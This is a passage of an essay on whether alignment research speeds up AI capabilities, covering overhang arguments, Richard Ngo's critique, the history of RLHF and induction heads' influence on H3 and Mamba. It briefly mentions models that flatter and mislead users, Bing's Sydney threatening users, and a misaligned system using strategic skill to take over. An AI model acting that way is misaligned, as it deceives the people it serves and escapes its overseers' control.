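He also strongly discouraged accelerating agents for the sake of safety, because companies would look for the same improvements anyway and one more person would add little. His case for publishing evaluations was mostly that companies and governments that understand what models can do are less likely to be caught unprepared. He guessed, very roughly, that this benefit was five to ten times as large as the harm from the acceleration.

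Alignment theory is certainly neglected, but that doesn't by itself imply a high $g$, because publishing an improvement reduces later gains only if somebody else would soon have found it anyway. If nobody was going to discover a theorem before powerful AI arrived, publishing it leaves later gains unchanged, and $g$ is close to zero. The overhang argument is therefore better suited to an easy trick that companies have overlooked than to a new theory of agents.

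One argument against keeping a capability insight secret is that secrecy may delay the gain but make it more abrupt. Suppose a theorist finds a far more efficient way to train models and hides it while companies go on buying hardware. If the idea leaks five years later, the companies can apply it at once on a much larger stock of computers.

### Ngo's objection to the whole criterion

Richard Ngo, who used to work at DeepMind and OpenAI, thinks researchers shouldn't rely on calculations like these at all. He says that the goal of advancing alignment faster than capabilities began as a background consideration at MIRI and became a central justification only later, as people influenced by effective altruism started to defend research by its expected consequences. The future could always go many ways, so a person who wants to do a piece of work can usually find a scenario in which it helps.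 Money, prestige and the wish to feel important all affect which scenario they find.

Ngo isn't confident that speeding up AI has been bad for the world, since showing that would take the kind of large-scale reasoning he distrusts. He is confident that people who tend to bring about the opposite of their stated goals, a pattern he calls "pessimization", shouldn't have much power. One of his examples is WebGPT, an OpenAI model that could browse the internet. Some alignment researchers worked on it because a model that can look things up might be more honest, and it became a direct predecessor of ChatGPT.

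He is especially critical of overhang arguments. Their proponents tend to choose an input they would like to speed up and assume that some other bottleneck will limit progress later. But people concerned with safety have found reasons to speed up algorithms, investment, public understanding of AI, and visas for AI researchers. If all of them are right, hardly any bottleneck is left. In Christiano's terms, everyone has assigned a positive $g$ to their own work, though the average has to be zero.

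Ngo recalls Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, telling him that faster algorithmic progress would help reduce an overhang of computing power. Ngo later heard that Altman planned to raise enormous sums for new chip factories, which would increase the supply. He had accepted the argument without questioning it, and now blames himself for avoiding the obvious doubt.

He also objects to the idea that somebody else would have done the work anyway. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT, its most likely competitors were other groups whose members also said they cared about alignment, and those groups were using the same excuse. In the ratio model, each researcher treats $r$ as a fact about the rest of the world, but that includes people reasoning the same way. If a hundred researchers each expect the other ninety-nine to take a harmful step regardless, all hundred may take it, even if each would have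 held back had the others done so.

#### His alternative

Ngo compares an argument about marginal impact to a promise to invest your money in a bubble and sell just before it bursts, which could work, but you should be very suspicious of anyone who offers. He suggests that researchers choose as if they were deciding for many people besides themselves, which rules out much work that looks helpful only while few others do it. He also thinks they should say publicly which beliefs a decision depends on, and admit it when those beliefs turn out to be false. He adds that they should sometimes be willing to give up money, prestige or power, and one of his examples is MIRI's decision to keep its research private.

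He considers research robustly valuable if it aims at deep scientific understanding and the people doing it have integrity. In the comments he proposed a stricter norm of treating any appeal to very hard-to-evaluate counterfactuals as a rationalization, unless the person making it has shown a lot of integrity, for instance by openly opposing a boss's harmful plans.

Theoretical research does well by this standard, and Ngo himself now works on agent foundations, the mathematical study of goal-directed reasoners, which includes logical induction and functional decision theory. But the standard doesn't settle whether to publish. Ngo is happy with research that investigates a real puzzle about neural networks even when it is fairly relevant to capabilities, and if Soares is right, a deep understanding of optimization would be very relevant to them. By Ngo's standard, that research would still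 be worth doing, but his praise for MIRI's secrecy suggests that he wouldn't always recommend releasing it.

#### Replies

Some commenters thought Ngo had misunderstood the overhang argument. According to one, the argument was that accelerating AI would make progress slower at each level of capability, because the world would reach that level with fewer computers. Nobody had claimed that it would delay powerful systems. Ngo had argued that anyone who expects a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems rapidly improve their own software on existing hardware, should see work to use up a hardware overhang as pulling the world towards it. But even in such a singularity, progress might be slower at each level of capability if there were fewer computers.

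The commenter is right that a process can start sooner and still run more slowly. That leaves the same trade-off as in Christiano's calculation, with the same uncertain numbers. Another commenter thought the timing had turned out badly, because AI may begin to improve itself just as spending on hardware is growing fastest.

Sam Marks, who leads an Anthropic team that studies how to supervise AI on tasks people find hard to check, gave the most detailed reply. He accepted that his choices resembled Christiano's and said he would change course if they had done more harm than good. But he thought Ngo had listed the harms and assumed the benefits were close to zero. Marks pointed out that today's models mostly refrain from damage they could do, largely reason in text that people can read, and give useful help on tasks with no checkable answer. All of these could have gone worse, and he thinks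 safety research deserves some of the credit. He did agree with Ngo that the arguments about overhangs look weak in retrospect.

Ngo answered that judging how much credit it deserves would require the counterfactuals that nobody can evaluate reliably, and that some of the good outcomes were luck. This is awkward for both of them. Marks is surely right that a list of costs can't show that a policy failed. But if nobody can estimate the benefits, the people who expected them had no good basis for their confidence either.

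Marks also disagreed about how to do science. He argued that researchers who avoid any question that might bear on capabilities will struggle to understand anything properly, and that practical applications help separate real insights from illusory ones. For a theorist, this advice conflicts with Wentworth's warning against demonstrations.

One reply made a more direct case for theory, using the researcher Wei Dai's distinction between safety problems that company leaders and governments can easily recognize and ones they can't. Companies have their own reasons to fix a fault that customers notice, and will do so whenever it appears. Solving it early mostly brings the next product forward, which leaves fewer years to think about the problems that nobody notices. Much alignment theory concerns these problems, such as what it would mean for a mind to keep its goals as its understanding of the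 world changes. Someone objected that a fault may be visible enough for a company to work on it, but not for the world to stop until it is solved, in which case early work on visible faults would matter too.

Jan Kulveit, who works with a group in Prague that studies complex systems and alignment, doubted that many people were in a position to follow Ngo's principles. At a retreat in early 2023, he and his colleagues discussed several ways to make language models more capable, such as letting them work through a problem in writing. They thought the ideas were obvious, wrote nothing about them, and went back to working on a theory of agents made up of other agents. Kulveit said nobody gives credit for this kind of restraint, and the group had trouble keeping people and raising money. Ngo replied that a small community that did reward it would achieve more in the long run.

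It is hard to say what Kulveit's group achieved by staying silent. Christiano reports that within two months of GPT-3's release in 2020, several people independently discovered the benefit of having a model write out its reasoning, so the general idea was already around. That makes the group's silence look less useful, though they could hardly have measured its effect at the time.

### Deliberately improving AI at alignment research

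In 2026, some safety researchers began to argue for advancing certain capabilities on purpose. Ryan Greenblatt and Julian Stastny want AI to become able to automate safety research earlier relative to when it reaches more dangerous milestones. They would prefer not to bring those milestones forward, but accept that some general acceleration may be unavoidable. A project at Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, set out to measure and improve models' conceptual reasoning, meaning reasoning about questions for which nobody has an answer key. Philosophy is the standard example, and much of alignment theory would also qualify.

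Wei Dai has suggested improving AI's strategic competence instead. A system that understood how poorly prepared everyone was might recognize that rapid self-improvement was too dangerous, and help people arrange a pause. He added that the same skill would help a misaligned system take over.

These proposals replace the ratio of alignment to capability with a gap between two dates. Suppose a project brings forward the automation of safety research by $x$ months and the dangerous milestones by $y$ months. The gap widens by

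$$x - y$$

With $x = 6$ and $y = 2$, automated safety researchers have four more months to work, but everyone whose work doesn't benefit from those researchers has two fewer. A critic of the proposals stressed this loss of time, which affects people campaigning for a pause or developing ways to verify how companies use their computers.

The critic also doubted that $x$ would be much larger than $y$. AI is bad at alignment research partly because it reasons poorly about messy questions without clear answers, and the same weakness limits its capabilities research. Training a model in one skill also tends to improve others. For example, training models on logic problems has improved their results on unrelated mathematics. According to the critic, a seemingly modest technique for improving answers, the instruction "let's think step by step", led to reasoning models, which developers train to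 work through a problem at length before answering.

Even a large $x$ might not help if nobody could trust the results. Current models can flatter users, mislead them and depart from the principles they were trained on. The critic would rather improve alignment directly. The critic also expects companies to improve conceptual reasoning by the time it matters most, by building larger models or training for it.

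In his reply to Ngo, Marks argues that some capability gains can help safety. He hopes that each generation of AI can help make the next one safe. To do that, it has to be good at tasks that nobody can score with a number, such as investigating an incident and writing an accurate report. If AI became very good at making money but stayed useless at this kind of work, people would face more dangerous systems with less help in making them safe. Ngo thinks the plan lacks a warning signal, because people could go on believing it was working until a takeover happened. He also suspects that if researchers had tried to automate alignment research a few years earlier, they might well have invented reasoning models.

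The critic noticed a tension in how some people defend these projects. They say that improving conceptual reasoning is quite tractable because companies have neglected it, but when asked about the effect on capabilities, they say that companies spend so much on AI that an outsider could hardly make a difference. If conceptual reasoning also helps build more powerful AI, it's hard to see how both can be true.

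The remaining possibility is a skill useful for alignment and little else. Philosophy is the most plausible candidate, but the critic wasn't convinced that a model could become good at philosophy without getting better at difficult open-ended reasoning in general. The critic would change their mind if shown examples of a method that improved a narrow skill and that developers couldn't put to other uses.

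## Human feedback training: from alignment proposal to commercial chatbots

Estimates of how alignment research will affect capabilities are mostly guesses about the future, so people on both sides also appeal to history. The example they use most often is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which researchers worried about AI risk helped to develop and OpenAI later used to train ChatGPT. Three questions help in judging any case like this:

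1. Did the later work draw on the earlier work?
2. Would the advance have come about as soon without it?
3. Did the contribution last in leading systems?

The answers can depend on which earlier work one means. RSA required Euler's theorem but not Rivest, Shamir and Adleman in particular, since Cocks had already found essentially the same cipher in secret. With RLHF, the earlier work could be Paul Christiano's theoretical proposals from the 2010s or the experiments that followed them.

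### Proposals for learning from human judgement

Christiano completed a PhD in learning theory and went on to run OpenAI's language model alignment team (Filan, 2021). In several early essays, he asked how an AI system could learn what to do from people's judgements of its actions.

In one proposal, an approval-directed agent chooses whichever action $a$ it expects its overseer to rate most highly:

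$$a^* = \arg\max_a\ \mathbb{E}[\text{overseer's rating of } a]$$

A system whose goal is to earn money may have a reason to hide a fraud from its owner. An approval-directed system wouldn't commit the fraud if it expected the overseer to disapprove after thinking it over. But a plan may be too complicated for any human overseer to judge.

Iterated amplification is meant to help with that. A person $H$ works with several copies of the current model $M_k$, splits a hard question into parts, hands the parts to the copies and combines their answers. The next model learns to give the answers that this whole team would give:

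$$M_{k+1} = \text{Train}(H \text{ with copies of } M_k)$$

For instance, to help a person judge a long book, each copy could summarize a chapter, and the person would read only the summaries. Repeating the process should produce models that can do much more than a person can, while each step relies on judgements a person can make. Christiano's critics doubt that the models would stay safe after being combined repeatedly.

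Both proposals need a model to learn from human judgements, which take time to make. Christiano (2023) recalls in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* that before 2017 most machine-learning researchers he talked to thought this was impractical and so took no interest in its deeper problems. He worked on RLHF to show that the basic version was feasible and to get people working on its flaws. He contrasts this approach with attempts to specify human values or corrigibility formally, so RLHF was partly an alternative to more mathematical alignment theory.

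### Teaching a simulated robot to do backflips

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program receives a numerical reward for what it does and adjusts itself to earn more. Writing the reward by hand is difficult for many tasks, even cleaning a table. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes a method for learning the reward from people instead. A person watched two clips of the program's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better one. A second neural network, the reward model, learned to predict these choices, and the program trained on the predicted rewards. These steps ran at the same time, so people kept judging new behaviour as it appeared.

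If $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the total rewards that the reward model assigns to the two clips, the predicted chance that a person prefers the first is

$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1} + e^{R_2}}$$

When two responses have equal rewards, the formula gives each a 50% chance of being chosen. A lead of 1 raises the higher-scoring response's chance to about 73%, and a lead of 2 raises it to about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make people's actual choices as probable as possible. The statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the formula in 1952, and it works much like the ratings that predict the winner of a chess game.

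With 700 human comparisons per task, the method nearly matched training on the true reward in a set of simulated robotics tasks. A one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour. Results on Atari games were more mixed, and with real human feedback the program never got past the first level of one game. Continued feedback also mattered. When people judged only early behaviour, a program playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to very long rallies.

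The paper draws little on alignment theory. Christiano and colleagues say their algorithm follows the same basic approach as work that Riad Akrour and others published in 2012 and 2014, and that their key contribution is scaling it up to deep learning. They cite Bostrom on the danger of giving a system the wrong objective, but none of Christiano's own theoretical essays. They also note that their setup could be seen as an instance of cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a formal model in which a robot tries to maximize a reward that only a human knows, but their algorithm doesn't rely on any theorem about that model.

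### From robots to language models

Christiano first tried the method on language in mid-2017, with an older type of network, and the results didn't look promising enough to pursue. Geoffrey Irving then joined OpenAI with a related proposal, in which two AI systems debate a question in front of a human judge. He built a larger team that completed its first RLHF project on language models in 2019. Christiano later took over the team, helped bring the method close to production, and left in early 2021 to return to theory.

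In *What just happened?*, Richard Ngo argues that the engineering departed from the theory from the start. Christiano's case for iterated amplification relied heavily on imitating people being safe, yet the team's papers added RLHF because it improved performance. Ngo thinks a far-sighted researcher who cared only about capabilities would have done little in those papers differently. Irving recalled that the team struggled to get models to follow instructions and then decided to "just make the language models stronger". Dario Amodei, who led much of that scaling, told a journalist in 2019 that he wanted a model strong enough to discuss human values with. According to Ngo, Christiano opposed the strategy internally.

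If that is right, alignment also served as a reason to build larger models. Christiano says the best argument that his group did harm is that safety-minded people helped train language models at all. He thinks RLHF matters less.

### How InstructGPT worked

OpenAI used human feedback to train a version of GPT-3 to follow instructions, and offered the resulting model, InstructGPT, to its customers. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes the three steps of this training.

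1. About 40 contractors wrote good responses to prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. This is supervised fine-tuning.
2. The contractors ranked between four and nine responses to the same prompt. A reward model learned from every pair in each ranking, which gives 36 comparisons when there are nine responses.
3. The model from the first step wrote new responses, and reinforcement learning adjusted it to earn higher scores from the reward model.

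The third step needs a restraint, because the reward model only imitates human judgement. It is most reliable on text similar to the responses people ranked, and a model that trains against it for long enough may find strange responses that score well but that nobody would like. So the training subtracts a penalty for drifting away from the model produced by the first step. For a response $y$ to a prompt $x$, the quantity to maximize is

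$$r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

where $r$ is the reward model's score, $\pi$ gives the probability of the response under the model in training, $\pi_0$ gives its probability under the starting model, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. If the new model is ten times as likely to give a response as the old one was, the penalty for that response is about $2.3\beta$. The final version also kept training on some ordinary text, to preserve skills that the feedback training would otherwise have damaged.

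### What the small model beat

Contractors preferred the responses of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3 with 175 billion. This is the paper's best-known result, and people cite it to show how much RLHF adds, but its significance depends on the baseline. Plain GPT-3 had learned only to continue text and often didn't treat a question as something to answer. Contractors also preferred the smaller model when GPT-3 received a prompt with examples to get it to follow instructions.

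Ngo quotes OpenAI's summary of this result against Christiano, but wrongly adds in brackets that the 175-billion-parameter model had been through supervised fine-tuning. Ouyang and colleagues did train a supervised model of that size, but in the chart Ngo cites, it is the baseline against which they scored all the others. The headline comparison is with GPT-3 without such training, so it can't show what Ngo needed it to, that RLHF beats supervised training.

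A less well-known result in the paper supports him. The full-size InstructGPT beat the supervised baseline about 73% of the time, so the comparisons and reinforcement learning added something that imitating the contractors' responses had not. However, the supervised model had learned from only about 13,000 prompts, and a company that spent its whole budget on writing good examples might have narrowed the gap. Beth Barnes, another alignment researcher, suggested that the small model's win might reflect overfitting to the people who judged it. Separate contractors who had produced none of the training data showed similar preferences, though they came from the same agencies.

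Ouyang and colleagues found that feedback training made GPT-3 more helpful than a hundredfold increase in size did, and used less than 2% of the computing needed for GPT-3's original training. They concluded that, for their customers' tasks, spending more on alignment was a better investment than training a bigger model.

Standard capability tests gave almost the opposite impression, because feedback training lowered scores on several public benchmarks, including reading comprehension and translation. Mixing ordinary text into the training removed only part of the loss. On those benchmarks, InstructGPT might well have passed the before-and-after test that *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* recommends, although it was about to become part of a very successful product. The training mostly made existing abilities, including harmful ones, easier to use, and such tests can miss that. When users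 explicitly asked for toxic text, InstructGPT's responses were much more toxic than GPT-3's.

### Would ChatGPT have come as soon without RLHF?

ChatGPT launched in November 2022. UBS analysts estimated that it had 100 million monthly users by January, which made it the fastest-growing consumer application they knew of. That month Christiano published his defence of the earlier work, arguing that RLHF wasn't yet very important commercially, that imitation worked nearly as well, and that other people would have adopted RLHF once it mattered.

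*Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* baffled Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum where it appeared. He considered RLHF the only substantial difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and guessed that ChatGPT had done as much for capabilities as $10 billion of investment. Christiano replied in the comments that the effect would have been very similar if OpenAI had used supervised learning on good dialogues instead. He thought ChatGPT succeeded because it was a conversational assistant that anyone could easily try, at a time when the public hadn't noticed how good language models had become.

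Christiano's main evidence was a comparison of two OpenAI models from 2022: text-davinci-002, which had supervised training, and text-davinci-003, which had reinforcement learning against a reward model. He thought the difference in quality was real but modest. Commenters pointed out that the models might also differ in other ways, such as their initial training data. The supervised model also depended on human feedback, because it had learned by imitating model outputs that human reviewers rated highest. The comparison can show how much the reinforcement learning step added, but it is weak evidence about what would have happened if nobody had worked on learning from human ratings.

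#### What the head of the project thought

John Schulman, who led the creation of ChatGPT, partly supported each side in a 2024 interview with Dwarkesh Patel. He said that someone fine-tuning GPT-3.5 without reinforcement learning could have got "pretty close" to ChatGPT, but that it would have been "non-trivial". One round of training on human-written examples wouldn't have been enough, he said, because a model has trouble fitting even excellent text that it wouldn't have produced itself. People would have had to edit the model's own outputs over several rounds, which "looks a bit more like RL".

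Schulman also said the chat format arose naturally, since his team had already built WebGPT and people who ask questions want to ask follow-ups. Google already had the chatbots Meena and LaMDA, though Schulman thought they were better suited to entertainment than to practical work. Part of ChatGPT's appeal therefore came from ideas that several companies were pursuing anyway.

#### The evidence from rivals

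Habryka looked for a company that had adopted RLHF independently of Christiano's circle. He excluded Anthropic because many of its staff had come from OpenAI. DeepMind would be a better test, but Ngo's account of the history weakens it. Irving moved there from OpenAI, helped start its first large language model, and led the development of Sparrow, a chatbot trained with RLHF. DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, later said he had expected the method to fail because it seemed too easy, but concluded that "you needed RLHF to build a real chatbot."

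That makes RLHF look less inevitable than Christiano suggested, at least on the schedule it followed, though any delay might still have been short. Once chatbots became valuable, any company could have read the 2017 paper's academic predecessors or invented something similar, and Christiano expected that Schulman in particular would have done so. Habryka replied that Schulman also cared about safety and might have avoided working on RLHF if somebody had argued forcefully that it would speed up commercialization.

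In February 2023, Microsoft released a Bing chatbot that became known as Sydney and sometimes threatened or insulted its users. Habryka, relying on another writer's guess that Microsoft had used supervised training, took it as a sign that a chatbot without RLHF wasn't commercially viable. Ngo cites Sydney for the same reason. One reply in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* blamed poor training instead, since Sydney repeated itself in ways that other models without RLHF did not. Sydney may show that one substitute for RLHF failed, but a better-trained one might have worked.

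#### Weeks or months

Habryka and Christiano were closer on numbers than their opening remarks suggested. Habryka put total investment in AI in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, counting it very broadly. An extra $10 billion would increase that by 2% to 5%, which Christiano said he could probably accept. Christiano guessed that without the release of ChatGPT, powerful AI would arrive one to four weeks later. Habryka estimated eight to sixteen weeks, because he thought the new money would go to unusually dangerous projects and might intensify a race between Google and Microsoft.

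These figures are for ChatGPT as a whole. Christiano guessed a few days for his own work on RLHF and early language models from 2017 to 2020. Habryka attributed at least half of ChatGPT's impact to RLHF, which would be four to eight weeks on his figures. None of these estimates is based on measurement, and credit for joint work is hard to divide. One commenter described two founders who would never have started a company without each other. Counterfactually, each is responsible for the whole company, so their contributions add up to twice its value.

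Still, even Habryka's estimate is a matter of months, and Christiano's isn't zero. Another commenter argued that the work did no good if others would have developed RLHF anyway, and did harm if they wouldn't have. Christiano answered that most research matters because it makes something happen sooner, and that the harms and benefits of that have to be weighed. He thought an early start gave safety researchers time to tackle harder problems before RLHF had much commercial value.

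It is doubtful that alignment researchers gained much from RLHF. Christiano admits that most of the methods meant to build on it didn't work well with GPT-3. He had expected debate and related techniques to become interesting with one of GPT-3's smaller versions, but was wrong by about two orders of magnitude in model size. He says researchers could have waited for others to develop RLHF and meanwhile worked on approaches suited to smaller models. Ngo is harsher, and says that to a first approximation the "next thing" after RLHF never came.

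### What remains of the method

RLHF has lasted, though developers have changed most of its parts. Constitutional AI moved much of the judging from people to models, and Ngo describes Anthropic going steadily further in that direction. Other researchers removed the reward model. *InstructionCP* (2024), a paper on adapting language models to new languages, lists several methods that do this. The best known of these is direct preference optimization, which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues proposed in 2023.

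It follows from a short piece of algebra. The policy that maximizes the reward minus the penalty has the form

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_0(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The last term is the same for every response to a given prompt, so it cancels when Bradley and Terry's formula compares two of them. A developer can therefore put the model's probabilities into the formula and train the model directly on people's choices, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning.

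There was hardly any gap between this theoretical result and its practical use, because the mathematics began from a system that people were already running. Engineers had the data, the models and a procedure they found cumbersome, and the derivation gave them a simpler one that takes a few lines of code. The work on approval-directed agents, by contrast, started with a question about machines that didn't exist.

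Companies disclose little about how they train their newest models, so outsiders cannot tell how much each variant contributes. Reasoning models also learn from problems with checkable answers, which do not require human preferences. But training on judgements about which response is better has outlasted the algorithm in InstructGPT, and all the companies in Ngo's history have adopted it.

### How far this is a case of theory

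Christiano's theoretical essays influenced RLHF mainly by giving him and his colleagues a reason to build it. Akrour's papers already contained the basic approach, so nobody needed the essays to find the algorithm. An engineer also could not have learned from the essays how to train a reward model on a few hundred comparisons or how strong to make the penalty. RLHF became more useful because people solved such problems and applied the solutions to a large pretrained model. Christiano had tried much the same idea on a weaker language model in 2017, without success.

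The case is therefore poor evidence that publishing a definition or a theorem makes AI more capable. The decisions that mattered were about what to build, where to work and which experiments to release. If Christiano had kept his essays private but still gone to OpenAI to build RLHF, the outcome would probably have been much the same. Habryka would have had much less to criticize if Christiano had published the essays but stayed in theory.

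But the case exposes a gap in the usual argument for low risk. Wentworth's "nobody cares" model is about outsiders, but here the theory's own supporters put it to use. They had a well-funded company behind them and believed that practical success would help them with harder alignment problems. Their demonstrations then gave outsiders a reason to care. A theorist judging a proposal's risk should therefore ask what its supporters plan to build, as well as what outsiders could do with the paper.

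Logical induction has had no comparable engineering programme. The theory behind RLHF's reward model is Bradley and Terry's method for ranking things by comparing them in pairs, which was 65 years old when Christiano used it to teach a robot to do backflips.

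## Interpretability and learning theory in the design of new models

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) owed little to theory. Research into how existing networks compute and learn is a closer test of the usual argument, because engineers have used some of it to design new models. The best-known case comes from interpretability, the study of the computations inside a trained neural network. As with RLHF, the questions are whether the later work drew on the earlier work, whether it would have come as soon anyway, and whether it lasted.

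### Induction heads

Most language models are transformers, which read text as a series of tokens. Each attention layer contains several heads, which move information from earlier tokens to later ones. A head computes a query from the current token, and a key and a value from every earlier token. It then copies most from the values whose keys best match the query.

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, studied a pair of heads that work together to continue a repeated pattern. Suppose the text so far is "The cat sat on the mat. The cat". The first head, in an earlier layer, has marked each token with the one before it, so "sat" carries a note that it followed "cat". When the model reaches the second "cat", the other head searches for a token with that note, finds "sat", and makes "sat" more likely to come next. This second head is the induction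 head. The rule is

$$[A][B]\ \dots\ [A] \to [B]$$

and it works for any $A$ and $B$, including random tokens that never appeared together in training.

The researchers worked at Anthropic and gave safety as their reason for the project. They hoped that understanding a model's internal structure would help people anticipate dangerous behaviour. They also suspected that induction heads account for most in-context learning, a model's ability to make better predictions as it reads more of a text. In 34 transformers they followed through training, induction heads formed during a short period early on, and in-context learning improved sharply at the same time. Disabling the heads in small models removed much of this ability. For large models, the evidence was mostly correlational.

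Later work supports the general picture. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports the effect of switching off every induction head in three models learning artificial sequences from context. The models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance. The model with 3 billion got much worse but stayed above chance, so it must have had another way to do part of the task.

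Induction heads now have a mathematical theory too. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) proves that training in a simplified transformer stays within a 19-dimensional part of the space of possible weights. Only three of those dimensions account for the induction head. The time the head takes to appear grows with the square of the context length, so doubling the context makes it take about four times as long. Engineers had begun to use the informal description three years before the theorem.

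### From a diagnosis to a new layer

Attention is expensive on long texts because every token compares itself with all the earlier ones. A text of 10,000 tokens needs about 50 million comparisons per head, and doubling the length roughly quadruples the number. A state-space model avoids this by keeping a running summary of fixed size. At each step it updates the summary $x$ with the new input $u$ and reads an output $y$ from it:

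$$x_i = Ax_{i-1} + Bu_i, \qquad y_i = Cx_i + Du_i$$

By 2022 these models did well on audio but poorly on language. In *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022) tried to find out why by training small two-layer models on two simple tests taken from the discussion of induction heads. In the first, a special marker appears in a string of letters, and when it appears again the model must produce the letter that followed it the first time. In the second, associative recall, the model is given pairs such as "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1" and then a single key, "a", to which the answer is 2.

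| Layer | Recall after a marker | Associative recall |
|---|---:|---:|
| Random guessing | 5.0% | 25.0% |
| S4D (state-space) | 35.6% | 86.0% |
| Gated State Spaces | 6.8% | 78.0% |
| H3 (the new layer) | 100.0% | 99.8% |
| Attention | 100.0% | 100.0% |

Fu and colleagues concluded that the existing layers lacked two abilities: remembering what came just after a particular event, and comparing tokens at different points in the text. They designed H3 to supply both. Like attention, it computes queries $Q$, keys $K$ and values $V$, but it combines them using two state-space models:

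$$Q \odot \text{SSM}_{\text{diag}}\bigl(\text{SSM}_{\text{shift}}(K) \odot V\bigr)$$

where $\odot$ means multiplying entry by entry. The shift model holds the last few keys, much as the first head in the induction circuit holds the previous token. Multiplying by $V$ lets a value through only when the right key came just before it. The diagonal model then stores that value for the rest of the text, and multiplying by $Q$ releases it when the key appears again.

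The new layer also helped with real text, as measured by perplexity, which is lower for better models. A model that always gave the correct next token a probability of 1 in 20 would have a perplexity of 20. Fu and colleagues trained six models of about 125 million parameters on the same web text. The hybrids kept two attention layers and replaced the rest.

| Model | Perplexity |
|---|---:|
| S4D | 24.9 |
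| Gated State Spaces | 24.0 |
| H3 | 21.0 |
| Transformer | 20.6 |
| Gated State Spaces hybrid | 19.8 |
| H3 hybrid | 19.6 |

H3 closed most of the perplexity gap with the transformer without any attention, and its hybrid, which added a little attention, beat the transformer. But a hybrid built from Gated State Spaces, a layer that failed both recall tests and was designed without the induction-head diagnosis, came within 0.2 points of the H3 hybrid. So the diagnosis improved perplexity by three points in a model with no attention, but made almost no difference in a hybrid, the kind of model companies mostly went on to build.

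Interpretability also contributed less to H3 than the story suggests. Fu and colleagues credit Olsson's group with the argument that such tasks explain in-context learning, but they trace associative recall itself to a 2016 paper on "fast weights", an older idea for giving networks a short-term memory. They describe H3 as loosely inspired by linear attention, a 2020 approximation of attention that needs less computation. Much of H3's speed came from a new way to run the calculation on graphics processors, which was unrelated to induction heads.

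Still, this case doesn't fit Wentworth's "nobody cares" model well. The induction heads paper appeared in March 2022 and H3 in December, so a university group with no part in the original research used it within ten months. The researchers needed only a behaviour that attention could produce and their own models couldn't, and a test that takes little computing to run. They didn't need to understand the whole circuit. An interpretability paper can therefore be easy to use even if its explanation is hard to follow.

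### Hyena and Mamba

Some of the same people soon built on H3 in *Hyena Hierarchy* (Poli, Massaroli and colleagues, 2023). They made the recall tests progressively harder, for example by enlarging the vocabulary, to see how quickly each kind of layer failed. Their Hyena layer alternates long filters over the text with multiplication by the input, for as many rounds as the designer chooses, and H3 is the case with two rounds. At 335 million parameters, Hyena matched a transformer's perplexity with 20% less computing, and on texts of 64,000 tokens the Hyena operation ran a hundred times as fast as a highly optimized version of attention. All the language models in the paper had fewer than a billion parameters.

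In an acknowledgement quoted in *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, a forum post about H3, Poli and colleagues say their work "would not have been possible" without research on the mechanisms of transformers. The comparison between the two hybrids is better evidence of interpretability's influence, because people write acknowledgements to be generous.

Gu and Dao (2023), in *Mamba*, used similar tests to find a different fault in earlier state-space models. In one test, the model must copy a list of words with filler scattered between them at random. The earlier models apply the same $A$, $B$ and $C$ at every step, so they can't store the words and skip the filler. Gu and Dao made $B$, $C$ and the step size depend on the current token, so the model can keep some tokens and ignore others. They say they built on intuition from this copying task and from induction heads, and they took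 part of the overall layout from H3. Their 3-billion-parameter model matched transformers twice its size.

The change also ruled out the method researchers had used to train state-space models efficiently. With fixed parameters, such a model can process a whole text at once as a single filter. Mamba's parameters are not fixed, so Gu and Dao had to write a new algorithm fitted to the memory of a graphics processor. The small tests suggested what the layer should do, but much of the work was making it fast enough to be useful.

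### Did the advance last?

When alignment researchers discussed H3 on a forum in 2023, the original poster thought this type of architecture was unlikely to become the state of the art. Lawrence Chan, another alignment researcher, agreed that the case should change few minds. He said other groups had credited interpretability for capability advances, but as far as he knew, none of those advances had contributed to leading models or persisted as models grew. He cited Rich Sutton's "bitter lesson", that simple methods which make good use of more computing power tend to beat designs that build in human insight.

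Large models now use layers derived from this research. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) describes the three hybrids in the table. The middle column gives the number of layers with a fixed-size memory.

| Model and type of layer | Fixed-size memory | Full attention |
|---|---:|---:|
| Nemotron-H, 56 billion parameters (Mamba-2) | 54 | 10 |
| Kimi Linear (Kimi Delta Attention) | 20 | 7 |
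| Qwen3.5, 397 billion parameters (Gated DeltaNet) | 45 | 15 |

In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. Raschka (2026), in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, calls it essentially a scaled-up version of Kimi Linear and by far the largest open-weight model at the time. According to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*, K3 scored close to the leading Western models on popular benchmarks but lagged well behind in mathematics and cyber capabilities. These results show that a model with this kind of layer can come near the frontier, but not how much the architecture contributed, because the article suggests that Moonshot may have trained K3 on other models' outputs. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish comparable descriptions of their models, so outsiders can't tell whether those models use this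 kind of layer too.

So Chan's view no longer holds for this family of layers. It's less clear whether interpretability is responsible, which depends on what the surviving layers contain.

#### Tracing the credit

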